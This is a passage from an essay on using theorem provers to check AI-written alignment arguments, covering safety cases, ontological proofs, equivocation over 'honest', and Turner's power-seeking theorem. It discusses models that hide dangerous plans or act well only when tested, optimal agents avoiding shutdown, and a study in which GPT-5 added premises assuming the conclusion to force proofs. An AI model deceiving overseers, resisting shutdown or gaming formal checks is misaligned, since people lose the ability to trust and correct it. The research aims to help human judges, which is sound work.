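Engineers who tried a similar method in computer security reported the same benefit. As Graydon describes it, Haley and colleagues proposed a formal "outer" argument that a system meets its security requirements, and informal "inner" arguments for each assumption of the outer one. One assumption might be that anyone with personnel-department credentials works in that department. The inner argument would contain the reasons for believing this and a list of what could go wrong, such as a dishonest employee. Haley and colleagues wrote in 2008 that building the outer argument first shows which assumptions security depends on. Some of their industrial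 partners didn't see the point and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments.

But the formal check shows only which premises the conclusion needs, not what is missing from them. In Rushby's example, the formal argument includes the premise that the three hazards are the only ones. With that premise the argument is valid, and PVS accepts it. Rushby then imagines sceptical reviewers who wonder what happens if the second and third hazards occur together. The reviewers have to think of this question themselves, since nothing in the formal argument points to it. The developers then add the combination as a fourth hazard.

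Graydon describes how such premises arise. Most safety arguments take roughly the form "we looked for hazards carefully and dealt with all the ones we found, so the system is safe". This argument is reasonable but invalid, because a hazard that nobody found could cause an accident. Changing the first part to "we found all the hazards" makes the argument valid but moves the uncertainty into that premise. This helps a judge see exactly where the uncertainty is, but the judge may reject the premise because it is a stronger claim than the engineers originally made. The many premises that GAAR had to add suggest that many AI-written arguments will need the same kind of change.

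### Smaller questions for the right specialists

Rushby writes that being able to concentrate on each item of evidence in isolation "seems a valuable benefit to me". Graydon objects that people sometimes have to see how an argument uses a premise before they can judge it. Rushby's best example depends on choosing the premise well. A simulation of a car's brakes contains equations that give the exact deceleration in any situation, but the safety argument may only need the maximum stopping distance. Experts should find it easier to settle doubts about that one number than about all the equations, because the premise claims less. Splitting an argument into shorter sentences does not by itself make its premises claim less.

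Strigini reports psychological findings that people judge probabilities much better by counting events than by reasoning about abstract probabilities. This favours testing P2 with planted deceptive answers over asking experts how reliable the overseers are. P3 can't be turned into a question about counting because nobody has a set of past models more capable than today's, so it is still very hard to judge even though it is a single sentence.

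Strigini and colleagues had asked experts to describe their reasoning as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims bear on which, with probabilities attached. Small networks helped Strigini and others to clarify and correct their arguments, but larger ones brought new problems. The diagrams looked easy to understand, so people could misread their formal meaning. People tended to build models too complex for them to check or even understand. Results that everybody knew were untrustworthy still affected decisions. Dividing a large model into parts could also introduce unintended assumptions, or lead people to use the same quantity slightly differently in different parts. All of these problems could also arise when people are given a list of thirty premises and a program has checked that the argument is valid.

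Sending each premise to a specialist, which sounds like the safest of the claims, works only if there is a specialist whose judgement deserves trust. That condition remains even though Rushby's system can keep the developers' approvals separate from the reviewers'. Strigini says that such trust needs its own argument, for instance that the expert has relevant experience and a record of accurate judgement in similar circumstances. Safety cases seldom included such an argument, and Strigini believed that in many important applications it would fail. In the example about M, somebody who has audited many training records could meet this standard for P1, but it is hard to see who could meet it for P3.

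An approved premise also doesn't record how confident the expert was. In Rushby's example, the reviewer either adds the approval or doesn't. An expert who thinks P3 is 70% likely to be true has to round up or down, and readers may never learn about the doubt. Strigini warns of an "uncertainty trough", in which decision makers are more confident in an analysis than the technical experts who produced it. Rushby suggests attaching probabilities to premises, but adds that these are hard to combine unless the premises are independent.

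Formal notation can make an argument harder to follow for people who haven't studied logic. Graydon notes that software engineers study it at university, while managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often don't, and a safety case has to inform all of them. Language models have made this less of a problem, since a system such as GAAR translates its formulas back into English, but the reader then depends on that translation being right.

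### Locating a disagreement

Rushby proposes giving every premise a switch, so that reviewers can turn that premise off and see whether the proof still works. He calls the switch a "defeater", a word that more often means a specific reason to doubt a premise or a step.

In the control system example, the developers add the combined hazard and claim that handling the second and third hazards separately is enough to handle both together. The reviewers doubt this premise and turn it off, and the proof of safety fails. The developers then offer a second reason, that an earlier system in a similar setting had handled a similar hazard, and the proof works again. The reviewers aren't sure the earlier system was similar enough, so they turn this premise off too, and the proof fails again. Finally, the developers argue that the two reasons are independent and that at least one must be right. The reviewers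 accept this and replace the two switches with the condition that at most one reason is wrong. The program confirms that the system is safe on that assumption.

This is an advantage over arguing about thousands of pages of prose. The reviewers did not have to agree on which reason was good, and they could see immediately how each doubt affected the conclusion. A reader who rejects only P2 in the argument about M would likewise know to ask for better tests of the overseers.

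But the condition that ended the dispute is a new premise that the conclusion depends on. The program can't check whether the two reasons could both be wrong. Locating a disagreement also doesn't resolve it, especially when it comes from different expectations about the facts, as it often did in TASTE.

### The experiments Graydon proposed

Rushby had called experiments the most important task for the future, and Graydon suggested five:

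1. One group of volunteers reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another reviews it for both informal and formal ones. The difference in time shows how much work a program could save, and the number of formal fallacies the second group misses shows how much a program could add.
2. Volunteers translate an argument into logic while the experimenters time them, allowing for practice and for previous training in formal methods.
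3. People from the professions that use safety cases read either a formal or an informal version of one argument. The experimenters compare reading speed and comprehension.
4. Volunteers fill in a standard template for a safety argument, with or without a tool that checks their entries, and the experimenters count the mistakes.
5. Assessors judge whether the evidence for a claim is good enough, using a formal or an informal argument. Since nobody knows the right answer, the experimenters measure time and agreement between assessors.

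Language models have changed the second question most. A program such as GAAR now does the translating, so people mainly have to check the result. The first experiment would take few resources to run on AI-written alignment arguments, and it would show whether the errors in those arguments resemble those in Greenwell's three cases. The fifth experiment comes closest to testing whether premises are easier to judge, but it measures agreement instead of accuracy. None of the five compares people who judge only the premises with people who judge the whole argument.

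### What theorem provers found in Gödel's argument

Formal checking has had its clearest success with a philosophical argument, Kurt Gödel's short proof that God exists. Gödel, a logician, worked on the proof for decades and wrote it down in 1970. He showed his notes to the logician Dana Scott, who discussed a slightly different version in a seminar, and philosophers have debated the argument ever since. Like a conceptual alignment argument, it rests on premises that no experiment can test.

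Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel’s Ontological Proof of God’s Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014), had programs prove Scott's version. It has five axioms about "positive" properties, a term that Gödel hardly explains:

- **A1.** Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- **A2.** Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
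- **A3.** Being God-like is positive.
- **A4.** Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- **A5.** Necessary existence is positive.

A God-like being is one that has every positive property. An essence of a thing is any one of its properties that necessarily implies all the others. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence. The programs proved from these axioms and definitions that a God-like being necessarily exists.

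One can doubt any of the axioms, but none looks absurd. Gödel's manuscript of 1970 contains A1, A2 and A5, and its definition of essence differs from Scott's in one detail: it doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. That omission makes the axioms contradict each other. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument*, explain how, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

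1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. Since nothing has it, there can be no exception to the rule that whatever has it also has some other property. So it necessarily implies every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything.
3. For a thing to have necessary existence, there must be something that has each of its essences. Nothing can have the impossible one, so nothing can have necessary existence.
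4. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing could have, and it too implies every property. By A5 it is positive, so by A2 every property is positive.
5. But A1 says that a property and its negation can't both be positive.

The theorem prover Leo-II found the contradiction automatically in 2013. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* (2016), nobody had noticed the contradiction since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. Benzmüller and Scott add that the philosopher Robert Adams had come close, by noticing the impossible essence and some of its undesirable consequences. Scott had unknowingly repaired the argument by requiring a thing to have its own essence, which he did because it seemed natural. A program confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding an example, with one possible world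 and one being, in which they all hold.

A person who judged the original premises one at a time could easily have missed the contradiction, because no single premise contains it. Suppose the judge gave A1, A2 and A5 a 90% chance each. Multiplying these gives a 73% chance that all three are true, but with Gödel's definitions the chance is zero. A solver that checks only validity, as in GAAR's published code, would also miss the contradiction.

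The repaired version has a stranger consequence. It implies that everything true is necessarily true, which philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. The God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna. In this argument, being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies all the being's properties, including this one. Under the argument, such a being also necessarily exists. It follows that it is necessarily raining in Vienna, and that nothing about the world could have been different. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) remark in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that one might even conclude that there is no free will.

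The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel first noticed the modal collapse, and theorem provers quickly confirmed it. Anyone who thinks it might not have rained must reject at least one of the repaired premises, even if each seemed acceptable when read alone. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted this result, so it doesn't refute the argument for everyone, but a judge should know about it before accepting the premises. A program can look for contradictions without guidance, but someone had to think of modal collapse before a program could test for it. Judges of an AI-written safety argument could likewise ask what else its premises imply, and whether they believe that too.

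Provers can also reduce how much people have to accept. Kirchner and colleagues report that in one reconstruction of Anselm of Canterbury's much older argument for God's existence, a prover needed only one of the three premises to derive the conclusion. Critics had objected to the strong logic of possibility and necessity that Gödel used, and the provers showed that a weaker logic was enough for his argument.

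Leo-II's output was so hard to follow that understanding and verifying the contradiction took a long time. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had to rebuild the contradiction in another system before they could present it in a form that non-specialists can read.

*Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) settled three questions that the 2025 paper had left open about whether versions of the argument still work under different assumptions about necessity, and two proof assistants confirmed the results. But the first answers depended on an axiom in which Gödel says that a combination of positive properties is positive, "for any number of summands". Taken literally, this includes a combination of no properties, which the proofs used. Benzmüller thought this shortcut would convince nobody. Requiring at least two different properties gave the same answers, although one version of the argument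 also needed a changed definition. Someone who judged the axiom alone would probably have pictured two or three properties and accepted it.

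## Whether the formal premises mean what the argument needs

A person judging a formal premise must decide whether the formal sentence means the same as the English one and whether it is true. A proof checker does neither. Faithfulness is how closely the formal sentence matches the English one. A judge who overlooks a mismatch may then give a good answer about the wrong sentence.

### One word with two meanings

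Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument. Aristotle described it around 350 BCE, and a program that sees only symbols can't catch it. Graydon gives a tiny example in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It has three premises about a fictional Desert Bank:

- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- Banks are adjacent to rivers.
- If X is a Z, and Zs are adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y.

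Prolog concludes that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The inference is valid, but one symbol stands for both a financial institution and the side of a river. Anyone who reads the two premises and the conclusion together sees the mistake at once, but someone who reads only one premise probably won't, because each premise is true in the sense that comes to mind first.

The argument about M has a less obvious version of this problem. P3, that M's kind of training makes a model honest, is plausible if "honest" means honest on questions like those in training. P4, that an honest model will not conceal dangerous plans, is nearly true by definition, but only if "honest" means honest in every situation, including ones that never came up in training. A judge who takes each premise in its most plausible sense can accept both, but the premises then use "honest" in different senses and don't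 support the conclusion.

Splitting the term into two predicates exposes the gap. Let HonT(x) mean that x is honest on questions like those in its training, and HonE(x) that x is honest everywhere. The two premises become:

- **P3.** ∀x ((Pen(x) ∧ Det(x)) → HonT(x))
- **P4.** ∀x (HonE(x) → ¬Con(x))

Z3 would now find the argument invalid. It could also produce a counterexample, a situation in which all the premises are true but the conclusion is false. In this one, M answers honestly whenever a question resembles its training but conceals its plans after release. To repair the argument, its author has to widen P3 to HonE, narrow P4 to HonT, or add a premise that HonT leads to HonE. Each repair states the doubtful claim in a premise, where a judge can see it.

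The ambiguity can greatly change the verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is certain of P1 and P2, gives P3 an 80% chance in the narrow sense, and gives P4 a 95% chance in the broad sense. If the two are independent, the chance that all the premises are true is 76%. If the judge used the broad sense throughout, P3 might drop to 40% and the total to 38%. With the narrow sense throughout, P4 might drop to 45% and the total to 36%. The judge can therefore reach 76% even though no consistent reading of the argument supports it.

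A program could help find such gaps without understanding the words. It could give a term a different symbol each time it appears, and test whether the conclusion still follows. In the argument about M, the proof would fail if the program split any one of the four predicates, because each links two statements. This would give people a short list of questions, though it wouldn't show that any term is ambiguous. One question would be whether the overseers "detect deceptive answers reliably" in the same sense in P2 and P3, which nobody can answer without seeing both premises. Tests with planted answers can support P2 only in a narrow sense, while P3 probably needs overseers who also catch kinds of deception that no tester thought of.

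Reading a premise alone can also make it look worse than it is. Graydon mentions claims about a program's running time that rest on the false assumption that nothing interrupts it. A judge might reject such a claim immediately, but it could be harmless if a later step in the argument allows for interruptions, and a serious mistake if none does.

### Which sentences have to match

An argument can still be sound if an AI model changes the meaning of a premise when translating it into logic. Suppose the judges read an accurate English version of the formula and correctly find it true. The conclusion still follows from true premises, although the argument is no longer quite the one the AI wrote. Mistranslation is dangerous when judges assess the original English sentence but the program has checked a formula that means something different. The formal conclusion must always match the English conclusion,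 because that is what people will act on.

Mathematicians who use AI to formalise their work already divide the checking this way. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 986,391 lines of AI-written Lean code that covers 20 research papers in economics and computation. People don't have to read most of it. The system puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, in a short file, and a person compares these with the paper. Garg reports that errors are most common in the translation from the paper into Lean, which Lean can't check. The system is meant for researchers who don't know Lean, but Garg concedes that checking the translations still depends on finding people who do.

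Even for a famous theorem, a proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and Lean checked the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one. When the paper was written, mathematicians were still reviewing the result, including whether the Lean statement matched the claim. Formal premises about words like "honest" and "deceptive" will need at least as much care.

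### How often translations go wrong

Models do not seem to cheat very often when they translate simple problems. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 logic problems in English. Each problem had premises and a conclusion. The model had to write the premises in Lean and attempt a proof to show whether the conclusion followed. It could cheat by changing the premises until the proof worked.

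In one version of the experiment, the models wrote the translation and the proof together and could answer that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, which they did in 27–43% of cases. Their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. In other versions, Kim and colleagues told the models which answer to prove, asking for the conclusion in one run and its negation in another. If a model proved both, either it had translated the problem differently each time or the problem was defective. The researchers sometimes added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that 95 of 124 wrong answers from these experiments rested on faithful translations.

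Unfaithfulness was more common when Kim and colleagues separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the translation, then had to write a proof without changing it. GPT-5 added new premises at the second stage 107 times in 909 runs. Of the 105 additions they classified, 59 assumed the conclusion. A program can catch added premises by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises at the second stage, but some of its original translations were already wrong.

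One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The argument needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't find a proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered that the result was uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had included the point that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The judge missed the mistake, although a program could have found it by comparing each formal premise with the conclusion.

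The judge also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Comparing formulas wouldn't reveal this error, because "adores" is a valid predicate. Someone has to compare the key to the symbols with the original sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model judge catches obvious fabrications but misses subtle changes of meaning. The judge can also miss errors in correct answers, so the study doesn't establish how many of the translations were faithful.

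People make mistakes in logic translations too. Kim and colleagues based their list of error types partly on an earlier analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, who confused "and" with "if", dropped negations and reversed conditionals. The English problems also had errors. Seven of the 203 from FOLIO, the expert-written set, had contradictory premises, and one had the wrong answer. These errors came to light because the models could prove both a conclusion and its negation. Programs are good at finding such contradictions once they have the formulas, as with Gödel's axioms.

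Checking a translation is harder when nobody has written a correct version to compare it with, which will be the usual situation for an alignment argument. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, divide the job into smaller checks. The theorem prover, Lean or a similar program called Isabelle, tests whether the formulas are well formed. A language model then checks four things:

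- **Grounding:** each symbol stands for something in the source or in a standard library.
- **Statement:** each formula means what its source sentence means.
- **Coverage:** every claim in the source appears in the translation.
- **Inference:** the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps.

When a check fails, the model that wrote the translation revises the faulty part, up to five times. On both mathematical test sets, this gave more faithful translations than any of the four methods Xu and colleagues compared it with. The check on individual statements filtered out more errors of meaning than the other three checks.

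The results also show that a prover's acceptance is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. On e-SNLI, a set of reasoning problems in everyday language, the prover accepted 99.7% of the translations from an existing method called Reflexion, but only 66.3% were both accepted and faithful. On ProntoQA, whose problems use much more regular language, every method was close to perfect on both measures. Alignment arguments are probably closer to the everyday language of e-SNLI. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the translations and judged their faithfulness, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

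Xu and colleagues also prove that adding checks can do harm. If a check wrongly rejects a correct translation, the model has to revise it and may make it worse. The system can then keep the worse version if no check covers the kind of change the model made, if the relevant check misses the change, or if the system prefers any version that is closer to a proof. In their experiments, a system with this preference accepted changes of meaning that its own judges had already flagged. A pipeline for alignment arguments should therefore check the meaning again whenever a revision makes the argument valid.

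### Revising a formalization until it makes sense

The philosophers David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller revise formalizations to find out what an argument means. They call their method computational hermeneutics, after the study of interpretation. They write a rough formal version of an argument, use a program to check whether it is valid, change a sentence or definition, and check again. Each test takes seconds, so they can try hundreds of variations. They judge the translation of a sentence by its effect on the whole argument, because what a sentence means depends partly on what follows from it.

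Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *A Case Study On Computational Hermeneutics*, applied this to an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. The argument has eight premises and goes roughly like this. Some abstract things, such as numbers, exist necessarily. Abstract things ultimately depend on something concrete, such as a mind, which explains why they exist. But something that might not have existed can't explain something that exists necessarily. So there is a concrete being that exists necessarily, which is how Lowe defines God.

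The first translation was invalid. A program called Nitpick found a counterexample in which something was abstract in one possible world (one way things could have been) and concrete in another. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller ruled this out by adding that abstract things are abstract in every possible world. The argument was still invalid, even with stronger rules about necessity, and Nitpick found a counterexample in which some concrete beings didn't exist. They added that whatever is concrete exists, and a theorem prover then found a proof. The proof relied on both additions and on the rule of logic that whatever is true is necessarily possible, none of which Lowe had stated.

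Over seven rounds of revision, they found several valid versions of the argument, and the same words mean different things in each. The table shows four of these versions.

| Round | A "necessary" being is one that … | "Explains" means … | What the proof also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | exists in every possible world | an undefined relation, which other premises connect to dependence | Abstract things are always abstract; concrete things exist; whatever is true is necessarily possible |
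| 3 | exists in every possible world | the reverse of "depends on" | Whatever is necessary is true |
| 5 | has an undefined property, the opposite of being contingent | the reverse of "depends on" | Nothing further |
| 7 | is necessarily either abstract or concrete | the reverse of "depends on" | Abstract things are always abstract; whatever is true is necessarily possible |

Lowe's fifth premise is that no contingent being can explain the existence of a necessary being. The English sentence is the same in all four versions but makes a different claim in each. A judge who is given only the English and told that a program found the argument valid doesn't know which claim to assess. Lowe had explicitly denied that explanation is just dependence in reverse, so he might have rejected three of the four versions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think the third version may be closest to what he wrote,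 but they prefer the seventh as a balance between interpreting the argument and improving it.

The method assumes that the author's conclusion follows and looks for a reading that makes it follow. This is a generous way to read a philosopher, but it is riskier for an argument about the safety of an AI system, because the program may keep adjusting definitions until an invalid argument becomes valid. The record of changes would still help judges, since each change marks a place where the original wording was not enough for the conclusion to follow.

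After each change, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also checked for consequences that the author would not want. They made sure that the premises were consistent and did not imply that everything exists necessarily or that every truth is a necessary truth. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) extends the idea to groups of related arguments, using two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. The translation of a sentence should not make bad arguments valid, and it should make as many good arguments valid as possible.

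These criteria could help with the word "honest". Suppose someone argues that M answered its training questions honestly, so it will be honest about its plans after release. Most readers would see that this doesn't follow without a further premise. But if a translation uses Hon(m) for both kinds of honesty, the premise and the conclusion are the same formula, and the argument is trivially valid. Trying the translation on this short, bad argument would expose the ambiguity more easily than reading P3 and P4 would, though somebody still has to think of a suitable bad argument.

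### A proved theorem about power

A theorem can raise the same problem even when its terms have exact definitions. Many arguments about the danger of AI rely on the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek it. In 2021, Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states, and its action determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward in the long run. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

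Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they consider many possible reward functions and average how well an optimal agent could do with each:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, and V* is the most reward an agent with that function could expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

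Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on, and if it stays on, it can move to place A or place B and remain there. Let the rewards for being off, at A and at B be independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. An agent that stays on can pick the better of A and B, which averages 2/3, so staying on gives it more power.

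The theorem is also about how many reward functions favour each action. Any three different rewards can be assigned to "off", A and B in six ways. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutting down is optimal in two of these and staying on in four. Swapping the rewards of "off" and A turns any reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. The general proof uses the same kind of symmetry. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues show that such symmetries exist in many environments where an agent can be shut down.

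Now imagine that an AI model offers people this argument:

- Optimal policies tend to seek power.
- Developers will train very capable AI systems to follow optimal policies.
- So very capable AI systems will tend to seek power.

A judge may accept the first premise because it is a theorem. But "tend" in the theorem refers to a count of reward functions, while in the conclusion it is a prediction about the systems people will build. Developers choose reward functions deliberately, not by shuffling numbers among states, so a developer who rewards shutting down on request may have chosen one of the minority that favour shutting down. "Power" also changes meaning, since the theorem's definition doesn't mention other people, and an agent alone in a maze can have plenty of it. The paper itself makes no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and leaves the step from optimal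 policies to trained ones for later work.

Turner came to think that this step was a serious problem. A May 2023 note by Turner at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that had presented the result, calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gave an extremely unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorem treats a reward function as a goal that the agent pursues perfectly, but in practice it is a signal that changes the model during training, and the trained model need not have reward as its goal.

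Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already raised some of this doubt, pointing out that real-world agents can't observe everything and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a decision-making process's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. They found that many kinds of decision-making meet this condition. Turner's note describes this later work as treating reward functions more realistically.

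The original theorem may be worth keeping. Some training algorithms would provably reach an optimal policy if they ran for long enough. Anyone who proposes a training method that would be dangerous at that point should be able to explain why real training will stop safely short of it. The theorem may also apply better to goals that a system represents internally and uses to make plans than to the reward function that trained it. The argument would then need a separate premise that the system has such goals, and the theorem provides no evidence for or against that premise.

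Critics have also argued that the result depends on how one describes the environment's states. If each state includes a log of everything the agent has done, even a disabled agent's useless actions lead to new states. The possible futures then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same power. One can reply that a sensible description would leave such differences out, but then people have to decide which differences should count, and the proof contains no rule for this.

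In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the wider use of the idea that power helps with many goals. Leading arguments for AI risk use this idea to support the claims that AI systems will seek power and that developers will struggle to find useful goals for which power isn't valuable. Even if power would help with most goals, the conclusion that real systems will pursue it requires a further premise. The dispute is about that premise, so a proof checker could have confirmed the theorem without affecting either side.

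## Premises that carry the whole argument

Anyone can make any argument valid by adding one premise. Suppose an AI model writes, "M answered 500 test questions honestly, so M will not conceal dangerous plans after release." The conclusion doesn't follow, but it would if the model added the premise "if M answered 500 test questions honestly, M will not conceal dangerous plans after release". In general, adding the bridging premise "if P1 and … and Pn, then C" makes any argument from premises P1, …, Pn to a conclusion C valid, so Z3 would accept it.

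This saves nobody any work, because to judge the added premise, a person has to decide whether the original premises support the conclusion, as a reader of the original argument already had to. A formal check can therefore succeed on every argument a model writes and still leave people with the same task.

A bridging premise of the form "if P, then C" also makes it easy to miscalculate the chance that both premises are true. In standard logic, the bridging premise is false only when P is true and C is false. Suppose a judge gives P a 50% chance, and C a 20% chance if P is true. The chance that P is true and C is false is then 40%, so the judge should give the bridging premise 60%. Multiplying 50% by 60% gives a 30% chance that both premises are true, but the correct figure is 10%. The two aren't independent, because the bridging premise is true whenever P is false. Judges can avoid the mistake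 by multiplying the chance of P by the chance that C is true if P is.

### The hardest remaining premise

A language model will rarely write a bridging premise this crude, so people need a way to tell whether a subtler list of premises has helped them. They can compare the hardest premise with the original argument. If that premise is no easier to judge accurately, the list has not made the task easier in the way that matters most for safety.

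The simple model of premise judging shows why. Suppose the judge rejects premise i with probability dᵢ if it is false and fᵢ if it is true, where both probabilities can differ between premises. If premise i is the only false one, the ratio that measures the strength of an acceptance is (1 − fᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ), because the other premises cancel out. In the argument about M, a judge might never make a mistake about P1, P2 or P4, but reject P3 half the time whether it is true or false. The ratio for P3 is then 1, so an acceptance is no evidence that P3 is true.

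Passing the test isn't sufficient, because false alarms on many easy premises can add up. The formal check can still help when an argument fails the test, since a judge who can settle P1 in ten minutes has more time for P3.

P3, the claim that M's kind of training makes a model honest, does badly on this test, because someone who doubted the original argument probably doubted that claim. P3 is also broader than the argument needs, since it covers every model and the conclusion is only about M. But if the author restricts P3 to M, it becomes "if M's developers penalised every detected deception and its overseers are reliable, M is honest". This is close to the trivial bridging premise, with "honest" in place of "will not conceal dangerous plans".

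The author could instead split P3 into smaller claims:

- **P3a.** If developers penalise every deceptive answer that overseers detect, and the overseers detect them reliably, the trained model gives no deceptive answers to questions like those in training.
- **P3b.** A model that gives no deceptive answers to such questions is aiming to be honest, and not just to avoid penalties.
- **P3c.** A model that aims to be honest on such questions is honest everywhere, including after release.

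Together these imply P3. Researchers could test P3a by training models in this way and counting their deceptive answers. P3b is harder to test, because a model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to avoid penalties could give the same answers in training. P3c is about situations that nobody has observed yet.

For example, a judge might give P3a a 95% chance of being true, P3b 60% if P3a is true, and P3c 70% if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 40%. Most of the doubt about P3 is now in P3b and P3c, and very little of it has gone away.

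The split is still useful because it shows that excellent training scores support P3a but provide little evidence about P3b. It also suggests testing the model in situations where its deception would apparently go unnoticed. A model that recognised the test might behave well for that reason, so good behaviour would support P3b without settling it. Splitting P3b again may not help. P3b would follow from "training produces whichever aim is simplest to learn" and "honesty is simpler to learn than avoiding penalties", but these claims are more abstract and probably no easier to judge. The split would mostly move the doubt to the new premises, as in Graydon's hazard example.

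### How a prover can look for circular premises

An argument begs the question when one of its premises assumes what the author is trying to prove. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, used PVS to look for such premises in Anselm's eleventh-century argument for God's existence. One simple version has two premises, in which "things" include those that exist only in the mind:

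- **Top.** There is something than which nothing is greater.
- **Greater.** If a thing does not exist in reality, something is greater than it.
- **Conclusion.** Something than which nothing is greater exists in reality.

The argument is valid. Greater is equivalent to "if nothing is greater than a thing, that thing exists in reality", so it amounts to the claim that the thing in Top is real, even though it looks modest.

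Rushby proposes three definitions. Let C be the conclusion, Q the premise under suspicion, and P all the other premises.

- **Strict begging.** Given P, Q is equivalent to C.
- **Weak begging.** Q becomes equivalent to C once somebody adds a modest further premise to P.
- **Indirect begging.** After routine steps with P, Q supplies exactly what the proof still lacks.

A prover can test for strict begging by running the argument backwards. Since the argument is valid, P and Q already prove C. The program then gets P and C and has to prove Q. In one version of Anselm's argument, there is a further assumption that of any two different things, one is greater than the other. PVS can then derive Greater from the conclusion, in roughly this way:

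1. By the conclusion, some real thing, T, has nothing greater than it.
2. Take anything that is not real. It must be different from T, so one of the two is greater.
3. Nothing is greater than T, so T is the greater one.
4. Therefore everything unreal has something greater than it, which is the premise Greater.

Without the further assumption, this derivation fails. There could be two things, one real and one not, with neither greater than the other. The conclusion would then be true, but Greater would be false. The proof works again if Rushby adds only that when nothing is greater than a thing, that thing is greater than everything else, so Greater begs the question weakly. People have to decide whether such an addition is harmless, because a strong enough one would make any premise count as begging the question.

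Rushby found indirect begging in a version that replaces Greater with "whatever is real is greater than whatever is not" and adds that something is real. The conclusion doesn't imply the replacement premise. But when Rushby ran the proof in PVS without it, the remaining step was to show that a particular real thing was greater than a particular unreal one. Generalizing that step to all things gives exactly the missing premise, which Rushby thought looked reverse-engineered. A program such as GAAR adds bridging premises to close gaps, so many of them are likely to beg the question indirectly.

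The trivial bridging premise always begs the question in the strict sense, since "if P, then C" is true whenever C is true. P3 in its general form doesn't, because M's good behaviour would not prove that every model trained the same way is honest. But P3 passes the strict test partly because it is stronger than the argument needs. If the author restricts it to M and adds that a dishonest model would conceal dangerous plans, the conclusion implies that M is honest, and the restricted P3 follows. An AI system could therefore pass the strict test by overstating its premises.

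The test also produces false alarms. It flags Top, although any argument that something exists needs a premise that supplies it. It would also flag ordinary reasoning by elimination. For example, an engineer might argue that a fault is in the sensor or the cable, and that it isn't in the cable, so it is in the sensor. Once the cable is ruled out, "the sensor or the cable" is equivalent to "the sensor". Rushby accepts the test's result for arguments of this form, but it seems too harsh, since the engineer could have known that the fault was in one of the two before testing either. Rushby concedes that the definitions only identify candidates and that people must decide which ones beg the question.

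PVS could also show whether a proof uses a definition. Rushby rewrote Greater in its shorter form and ran the proof in PVS without the meaning of "than which nothing is greater", and it still worked. An argument like this would prove the existence of anything put in that phrase's place, including the most perfect island, which Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo used to mock the original. Judges of an AI-written argument could ask for the same check. A long technical definition of "honest" shouldn't make the conclusion more convincing if the proof never uses it.

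### When a hidden conclusion is harmless

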